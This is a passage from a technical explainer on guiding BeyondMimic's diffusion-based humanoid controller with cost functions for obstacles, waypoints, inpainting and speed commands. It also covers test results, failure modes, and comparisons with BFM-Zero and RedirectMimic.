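| 0 (touching) | 3.80 | 20 |
| −0.1 m (inside) | 6.30 | 30 |

A plain logarithm would be infinite on contact and undefined inside the obstacle, which is a problem because a half-denoised trajectory can easily run through a wall. The second line of the formula replaces the logarithm at close range with a curve that stays finite, so a body inside the obstacle gets a strong push outwards.

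Checking each part of the robot's body also allows finer movements than steering around an obstacle. If only one hand is about to hit a shelf, the push acts on that hand. The model may then pull in the arm, if its training data makes that movement plausible.

### Adding costs together

The obstacle cost alone gives the robot no destination, so it has to work together with another cost. In August, Liao and colleagues combined obstacle avoidance with walking to a waypoint, but they printed no formula for the combination. The derivation suggests a simple one. If a trajectory has to satisfy two conditions, their likelihoods multiply:

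$$e^{-w_1G_1}\,e^{-w_2G_2} = e^{-(w_1G_1+w_2G_2)}$$

The cost functions therefore add together, and so do their gradients. The weights determine how much of one goal the robot gives up for the other.

A simple calculation can treat the robot as a single body and give both costs a weight of 1. The waypoint is 2 metres straight ahead and pulls with a strength of 3.9. The nearest surface of a pillar is 0.3 metres away, 20 degrees to the left, and pushes with a strength of $1/0.3$, or 3.3. This push has a backward component of 3.1 and a rightward component of 1.1. Adding the pull and the push gives 0.8 forwards and 1.1 to the right, so guidance steers the robot to the right of the pillar.

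If the pillar is directly between the robot and the waypoint, nothing pushes the robot to either side. The two forces balance about 26 centimetres from the pillar, and the robot could stop there. Random noise and the sway of a normal walk may get it past a narrow pillar. A wide wall is harder, because the robot would have to walk away from the waypoint for a while, which raises the cost.

### Filling in a motion

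Motion inpainting, which the team added in November 2025, lets an operator specify a few poses or moments and leave the rest to the model. The name comes from image editing, where a program fills in the missing part of a picture. In Frontier's summary, inpainting is one of the tasks that Liao and colleagues solve with classifier guidance, so the given poses act as another cost. A simple cost of this kind would be

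$$G_{\mathrm{in}}(\tau) = \frac12\sum_{(b,t')\in K}\lVert P_{b,t'} - p^*_{b,t'}\rVert^2$$

where $K$ contains only the bodies and moments that the operator has specified, $P_{b,t'}$ is the predicted position of body $b$, and $p^*_{b,t'}$ is its target. For example, if the right hand should be at a certain point in 0.3 seconds and the model predicts it 0.2 metres too low, the cost is 0.02, and guidance pulls the hand upwards with a strength of 0.2. The model works out the steps, the lean and the movement of the arm that would bring the hand there.

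Another method, blending, writes the given poses directly into the trajectory during denoising. *Generating Detailed Character Motion from Blocking Poses* (2025) describes both blending and guidance as standard in animation, but found that neither produced plausible motion from an animator's rough draft poses. It got better results by blending only at certain denoising steps. The timing of the blending is also central to *Interactive Generative Motion Editing via Scheduled Inpainting* (Agrawal, Borer and colleagues, 2026), which presents an animation tool that works in real time. The tool can join two clips, extend a clip, or change a clip when the user drags a point.

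Guiding the model with a cost function has one advantage over writing a target pose into the trajectory. A physical robot may be unable to reach the pose without falling, and guidance can let the prediction miss it by some amount, whereas writing it in forces the prediction to include it.

However, guidance may be too weak when there are few targets. *Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* (2023) warns that a diffusion model can easily ignore such sparse signals. A target for one hand at one moment affects three of the roughly 3,000 numbers in the August model's predicted states, so the network may remove the nudge as noise. Increasing the guidance weight can make the hand jump to its target for a single moment and back.

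### How hard to pull

Every cost needs a weight, and no single weight suits every command. Suppose that walking speeds in the training data follow a bell curve with an average of 1.0 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.3. For a single moment with the cost $\tfrac{w}{2}(v-g)^2$, where $g$ is the commanded speed, the most probable speed is

$$v = \frac{1.0/0.3^2 + w\,g}{1/0.3^2 + w}$$

| Weight $w$ | Command of 1.5 m/s | Command of 4 m/s |
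|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 m/s | 1.25 m/s |
| 10 | 1.24 m/s | 2.42 m/s |
| 100 | 1.45 m/s | 3.70 m/s |

With a low weight, the robot hardly responds to a reasonable command. Raising the weight makes it follow that command well, but also lets an unreasonable command pull the predicted speed to 3.70 metres per second, nine standard deviations above the average. The training data contains no examples of such speeds, so the network's actions may make the robot fall. Limiting the joystick's range is one way to prevent this.

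Distant waypoints cause the same problem, because the pull grows with distance. It rises from 3.9 at 2 metres to 20 at 10 metres, even though the robot can cover only a small part of either distance within the prediction horizon. An operator can avoid this by setting a series of closer waypoints.

A squared cost has the opposite problem with small errors, which it corrects only weakly. An error of 1 centimetre produces a hundredth of the pull of an error of 1 metre. This may partly explain why, according to Frontier's summary, Liao and colleagues found that guidance works better for coarse goals than for fine ones.

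Guidance also depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions. If the model predicts 1.0 metre per second but its actions produce 0.8, the cost for a command of 1.0 is zero and guidance doesn't correct the error. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy, and adds that the cost should emphasise things the robot's actions can change. This second point matters most for robots that predict camera images, where lighting and background can dominate the cost, whereas BeyondMimic's costs use only the positions and speeds of the robot's own body.

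### Goals that guidance can't reach

Some movements are so improbable that no reasonable cost would make them likely. If the robot is walking and a cartwheel is a million times less likely than another step under the model, the cartwheel's cost would have to be lower by $\ln(10^6)$, or 13.8, just to make the two equally likely. In August, Liao and colleagues described each skill as a curve, with transitions where curves cross. Guidance can move the robot from one curve to another near a crossing, but the model gets stuck if the desired skill is too far away. Frontier's summary of the later preprint still lists getting stuck in a repeated motion as a failure.

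The goal also has to be a differentiable formula, so that a small change in the trajectory changes the cost smoothly. The distance to the door works as a cost. A cost of 0 when the robot has reached the door and 1 when it hasn't is useless, because moving one centimetre closer doesn't change it. "Dance more gracefully" has no obvious formula, but a developer could train a network to score gracefulness and use its gradient, much as image generators use a classifier.

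The cost function can use only what the model predicts or what the software can calculate from those predictions. BeyondMimic's August model predicts the positions and velocities of the robot's body, so a cost function can guide a hand to a door handle. But the model doesn't predict the door's angle. To guide the robot towards opening the door, a developer would have to add a formula for how the hand moves the door, and the training data would have to include suitable movements.

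Guidance can't plan beyond the prediction horizon, which is 0.64 seconds in the later preprint. At 1 metre per second, the robot plans only 64 centimetres ahead. It can step around a chair but can't find a route to the next room through a door behind it. A separate planner could find the route and give the robot one waypoint at a time.

### Training on commands instead

The usual alternative is to train the network to follow commands. *MaskedMimic* does this for simulated characters by hiding parts of a motion and training one controller to fill them in. A joystick command, a path or a target for one hand is then a partial description of a motion. The controller learns to follow these descriptions in simulation and needs no cost gradient when it runs. However, it may not be able to use a kind of goal that was absent from training, such as keeping the left elbow away from a shelf.

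Diffusion models trained on commands often use *classifier-free guidance* to make the command more effective. At each denoising step, the network makes one estimate with the command and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

If the estimates for one number are 0.6 with the command and 0.4 without it, a weight of 2 gives 0.8. *SENTINEL* (2025), which controls a humanoid through written instructions, tested different weights. Higher weights made the movements match the instructions better but lowered the success rate, so learning commands in training doesn't remove the trade-off between following them and staying stable.

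*PredActor* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary, using classifier-free guidance for commands learned in training and classifier guidance for new goals. It also notes that models that generate states and actions together have a practical weakness, since they often need the robot's full state and therefore a good state estimator. Its model runs entirely on the G1's onboard computer at 50 steps per second, while BeyondMimic's August model needed an external computer.

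A developer can also train a new policy for each task. *DreamControl-v2* uses a guided diffusion model during training to generate reference trajectories, then trains policies on them with reinforcement learning. Such a policy can improve at the task through trial and error in simulation, including from falls. BeyondMimic does no training on the new task, and its first attempt can be on the physical robot, with the task specified by only a few lines of formula.

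## How the robot did on tasks it was not trained for

In August 2025, Liao and colleagues steered a merged model that had learned only walking. On a physical G1, it followed joystick commands, walked to waypoints and avoided obstacles. In November, they tested a model that had learned many more movements, including running and cartwheels.

| Task | Model | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four joystick commands, 3 seconds each | August | probably simulation | 80% of 50 runs succeeded |
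| Walking at a commanded speed | November | simulation | 12.14% error |
| Running at a commanded speed | November | simulation | 13.65% error |
| Cartwheel | November | simulation | 95% succeeded |
| Joystick control | August | physical robot | demonstrated |
| Changing from walking to running | November | physical robot | demonstrated |
| Walking to waypoints | August and November | physical robot, with motion capture | demonstrated |
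| Avoiding obstacles | August and November | physical robot, with motion capture | demonstrated |

Neither the August preprint nor Frontier's summary of the November preprint reports how many attempts the physical robot made in the demonstrations. The demonstrations are evidence that the robot can do each task, but not of how often it succeeds.

### Following speed commands

The August preprint doesn't specify whether the 50 joystick runs were simulated. They probably were, because the joint-angle model failed all 50, and that many failures could have damaged a real robot.

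The body-position model failed ten times. Each run lasted at most 12 seconds, so the total steering time was at most ten minutes. Some of the failures may not have been falls.

Frontier's summary gives the November model's errors in following speed commands. If Liao and colleagues calculated them as a share of the commanded speed, a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second was off by about 0.12 metres per second, and one told to run at 3 metres per second was off by about 0.41. Some of this error is unavoidable because the pelvis speeds up and slows down within every step, even when the average speed is right.

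An error of this size matters little to someone steering with a joystick, who can push the stick a bit further if the robot is always 12% too slow. A program that sends speeds without checking the robot's position would have more trouble, because after ten seconds at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, the robot would be 1.2 metres short.

To make the robot run, the operator only has to raise the commanded speed. In a normal walk, the body travels over the standing leg in an arc, and gravity has to hold it on that arc. With leg length $L$, this works only up to a speed of

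$$v = \sqrt{gL} = \sqrt{9.81 \times 0.6} \approx 2.4 \text{ m/s}$$

for a robot with 60-centimetre legs. The recordings therefore contain slow walks and fast runs, and a high commanded speed makes a run the more plausible continuation. The two gaits also overlap at moderate speeds, where people may either walk fast or jog, so guidance doesn't have to take the model far from familiar movements.

### Cameras around the room

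In the waypoint and obstacle demonstrations, motion-capture cameras provided the positions of the robot and the objects around it, so the robot did not have to find the obstacles with its own sensors.

This makes the task much easier, because the obstacle cost depends on the distance between the robot and each surface. If the robot is 30 centimetres from a pillar, the cost pushes it away with a strength of 3.3. If the position estimate is wrong by 10 centimetres, the strength is 2.5 or 5 instead. With an error of half a metre, the robot might walk into the pillar while the calculated cost stays low.

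The demonstrations are good evidence that steering works when the robot has accurate information, but they show little about how it would manage in an unfamiliar building. Joystick control depends less on the cameras because it needs no map, although in August the team also used motion capture to improve the estimate of the robot's own state.

In August, Liao and colleagues transferred only some of the tasks in *Diffuse-CLoC* (2025) to the physical robot. For example, none of their three cost functions included a goal for a single hand.

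### Combining walking with kicks and rolls

NetEase reports that the robot can go from joystick-controlled walking into a roll, a spin-kick or a flip-kick, then return to walking. This would be much more impressive than combining walking and running, because a walking robot is never in a position that resembles the middle of a flip-kick.

It is less clear whether a real or simulated robot performed these combinations. The report mentions them while explaining how the diffusion model works, and doesn't specify there which it was. In Frontier's account of the November preprint, Liao and colleagues' hardware results with the merged model are obstacle avoidance and the change from walking to running. The cartwheel figures come from simulation.

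The physical G1 performed aerial cartwheels, spin-kicks and flip-kicks using tracking policies that followed a recording. A video of a real flip-kick therefore does not prove that the merged model produced it, or that an operator could have requested it during a walk.

The November abstract includes motion inpainting among the skills that transferred to hardware, but Frontier's more specific list of real-world results does not mention it.

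### What was new about the tasks

The preprint and the press reports describe these tasks as absent from the model's training. This is true of the goals, since the training data contained no joystick commands, waypoints or pillars, and the network has no input for them.

However, the movements still came from the recordings. To get around a pillar, the August model could use the steps and turns of people walking around a studio. Its training recordings included no crawling, so no cost function could have made it crawl under a table.

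Joystick control is probably the least surprising result. Every training trajectory includes the robot's speed, so the model has learned which movements go with which speeds, and the cost function only has to select among them. Avoiding obstacles requires more, because the model has to combine familiar steps to get around an arrangement of objects that no performer had to avoid.

Some transitions between skills may also come from the training data. In a long LAFAN1 recording, a performer may go from walking to a jump, or from a cartwheel to walking, and a model trained on that recording can reproduce the transition. A fairer test would remove every transition from walking to a particular kick, train the model on the rest of the data, and check whether the robot can still go from walking to that kick.

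The tracking policies had to perform familiar movements on new ground, whereas the steered tasks had new goals and, in the demonstrations with motion capture, a carefully measured space. According to 网易, the team took the robot outdoors onto soft soil, fallen leaves and uneven ground, none of which had been part of the training. It still crawled, performed martial arts moves, and did aerial cartwheels and several ordinary cartwheels in a row. In an aerial cartwheel, its pelvis turned at an average of 7.01 radians per second (about 400 degrees per second), compared with about 7.75 reported for skilled people, and the robot landed with almost no extra steps.

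### Where the merged model fails

Frontier's summary of the November preprint lists several failures. In one, errors in estimating the robot's state affect the motion the model generates.

A tracking policy can work without the robot's position and linear speed, but the merged model cannot easily do so because it predicts both and the cost functions depend on them. Suppose a robot is standing still, but its estimator gives a forward speed of 0.5 metres per second. In the training data, a robot moving at that speed is usually in the middle of a step, so the model may generate a step. If the operator has commanded a speed of zero, guidance also makes the robot lean backwards to brake, even though it isn't moving. In August, Liao and colleagues saw occasional failures of this kind during the diffusion model's recovery attempts, because the estimator's assumptions about contact can be wrong at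 those times.

The model predicts only 0.64 seconds ahead, little more than one step of a normal walk, which is too short for planning longer movements. For example, an operator might want a kick two seconds from now and specify only the pose at its highest point. If that pose is used in a cost function over the predicted moments, it has no effect for the first 1.36 seconds, and by then the robot should have finished most of its run-up. The operator can specify the run-up too, but this leaves less of the planning to the model.

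*Diffuse-CLoC* describes its tasks as long-horizon and reports that they need no separate planner. This is consistent with the failure in BeyondMimic, because a long task may need only short plans. For example, walking past twenty pillars may take a minute, but the robot can deal with each pillar when it gets there.

The robot also tends to stumble at the start and end of motions. Frontier's summary gives no cause, but it may be the way diffusion models usually learn from recordings. The training program cuts each recording into overlapping pieces. If each piece has 32 predicted steps, a moment in the middle appears in 32 pieces, while the last moment appears in only one, so the model trains much less on the ends. It also has no example of what to do after a recording stops, which is a problem if the performer stopped mid-movement.

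Guidance also works better for coarse goals than for fine ones. A squared cost pulls only weakly on small errors, and in the simple form of guidance described earlier, the pull also shrinks with the square of the noise strength. If a hand is 3 centimetres from its target and the noise strength has fallen to 0.25, a cost of half the squared distance moves the estimate by

$$0.25^2 \times 3 \text{ cm} \approx 0.2 \text{ cm}$$

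Guidance is stronger earlier in the denoising, but at that stage noise still hides exactly where the hand will be. The method is therefore much better suited to walking around a chair than to pressing a button.

Finally, the model can get stuck repeating a pattern. Its short memory is a plausible cause. At 50 steps per second, the August model's history covers only 0.08 seconds. If a dancer repeats a move eight times and then turns, the model cannot count the repetitions, because each one looks the same over such a short period. At best, it learns a one-in-eight chance of turning after each repetition. The chance that it is still repeating the move after 20 repetitions is then $(7/8)^{20}$, or about 7%.

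### Did the latent model help?

Liao and colleagues listed switching between skills as a key limitation in August and as a strength in November. The latent model probably made switching easier, but some of the improvement may have come from training the new model on a wider range of movements, which may have included useful transitions.

The cartwheel comparison isolates the latent's effect better, since removing the latent reduced the success rate from 95% to 5%. But it is unclear from Frontier's summary whether the robot had to enter the cartwheel from another skill. The result is therefore strong evidence that the latent helps the robot perform a difficult movement, but weaker evidence that it helps the robot move into one from another skill.

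The latent encodes actions, so there is little reason to expect it to correct a wrong speed estimate or extend the prediction horizon. The November list also still includes getting stuck, but now describes it as repeating a motion pattern rather than failing to reach a distant skill.

### Staying still in unfamiliar situations

In August, Liao and colleagues noticed that the diffusion model mostly kept the robot still in situations unlike its training data, such as when the robot fell or the frame from which it hung for safety got in its way. An operator could then put it back on its feet. According to the team, policies trained with reinforcement learning often behave erratically in such situations.

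BeyondMimic suggests that this could make the robot safer around people. That would be useful, because a person has to get close to a fallen robot to pick it up, and a thrashing leg can injure them.

The team did not explain this behaviour, but it may come from the network's tendency to average the outputs that fit its input. If the input resembles nothing in the training data, that average may be close to an ordinary standing pose, which the joints then hold. Training a policy by trial and error does not create a similar tendency toward moderate commands in situations it never practised.

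The evidence is only an observation. The August preprint doesn't report how many times the robot fell, or any measurements of joint speeds or contact forces. A proper test would run both the diffusion model and an ordinary tracking policy from many unfamiliar positions, and measure how fast the robot's limbs move and how hard they push.

The model in these observations had also learned only walking. The calm behaviour may not carry over to the later model, because a model trained on kicks and rolls can revert to more energetic movements, and if its data includes rolling, it has been trained on positions close to lying on the floor.

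Staying still isn't always safe. A robot that freezes mid-run falls over, possibly onto someone. The motors also stay on, so a person who bends a joint has to push against them. An operator would still need the emergency stop.

### Other ways to give a robot new goals

Reinforcement learning can train a robot without making its behaviour erratic. BFM-Zero, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, also uses it to train one policy for many goals, and its developers focused particularly on falls. Lindahl (2025) reports in *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* that one of them had seen other humanoids "panic and flail violently" when they lost their balance. When someone pushed the robot running BFM-Zero, it took a few running steps and recovered. When it did fall, it got up smoothly.

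BeyondMimic's August model mostly waited for a person to help, while BFM-Zero returned to standing by itself. Getting up without help is more useful in a home, but it could be less safe because someone may be leaning over the robot when it moves.

BFM-Zero encodes goals, motions and rewards in one shared space, so an operator can give the same policy a position to reach, a motion to copy or a reward to maximise. During training, the policy explores without a separate reward for each behaviour. The approach came from Meta Motivo, an earlier system for virtual humanoids, and physical robots have used it to box, dribble a ball and dance.

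Like BeyondMimic, BFM-Zero accepts new goals without retraining. Its policy practised reaching many goals by trial and error during training, while BeyondMimic calculates the effect of each cost during denoising. A reward in reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient, so a goal such as "be behind the line" may be easier to express in BFM-Zero than in BeyondMimic, where the cost has to change smoothly.

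It is hard to tell which system follows new goals more reliably, because Lindahl describes demonstrations without giving success rates, and the two teams tested their robots on different tasks.

Early imitation controllers that combined a motion recording with a task reward let the robot practise the actual task and experience failures. But Liao and colleagues point out that each controller learned only one task in one style.

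*RedirectMimic* addresses a narrower problem. It starts with a policy already trained to track human motion and teaches it to replace one kind of arm movement while copying the rest. For example, the robot can keep its arm down when the person in the recording reaches overhead. The policy still receives the original recording as input, but training rewards it for following an edited version.

Its developers compared this with simpler rewards on a simulated G1. A run succeeded if the robot avoided the unwanted movement, didn't fall and kept the rest of its body within 10 centimetres of the original motion on average. The overhead test covered 149 passages and the test of fast outward arm movements covered 173, with 16 runs of each passage:

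| Method | Success, overhead reach | Arm error | Success, fast extension | Arm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tracker | 24.5% | 23.8 cm | 72.5% | 17.7 cm |
| No reward for copying the arm | 40.8% | 22.4 cm | 89.7% | 15.8 cm |
| Reward for moving the arm away from the original | 65.0% | 17.1 cm | 85.7% | 17.4 cm |
| *RedirectMimic* | 94.2% | 7.9 cm | 87.4% | 14.3 cm |
| Original tracker, given the edited recording | 97.2% | 4.6 cm | 80.3% | 7.9 cm |

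The arm error is the arm's distance from the intended replacement movement. To avoid overhead reaches, the robot needed a specific alternative movement. With no reward for the arm, the robot still tended to raise it, because the rest of the reward favoured movements close to the original. Fast extensions were easier to prevent because the arm only had to move a little more slowly, and all three retrained policies prevented them about equally well.

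The method in the last row needs no retraining, but someone must be able to edit the recording before the robot receives it. It worked slightly better than *RedirectMimic* for overhead reaches. For fast extensions it caused more falls (10.3% compared with 6.4%), probably because the retrained policy in *RedirectMimic* had practised the replacement and learned to stay balanced while performing it.

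BeyondMimic could express a similar rule as a cost. If $h_{t'}$ is the predicted height of the wrist above the shoulder in metres, a cost of

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+H} \max(0,\ h_{t'} - 0.2)^2$$

would be zero while the wrist stays less than 20 centimetres above the shoulder, and would push it down when it goes higher. An operator could add this rule in seconds, whereas *RedirectMimic* used 15,000 training iterations for each of its two rules. In August, Liao and colleagues tested no cost of this kind, so there is no success rate to set against the 94.2%.
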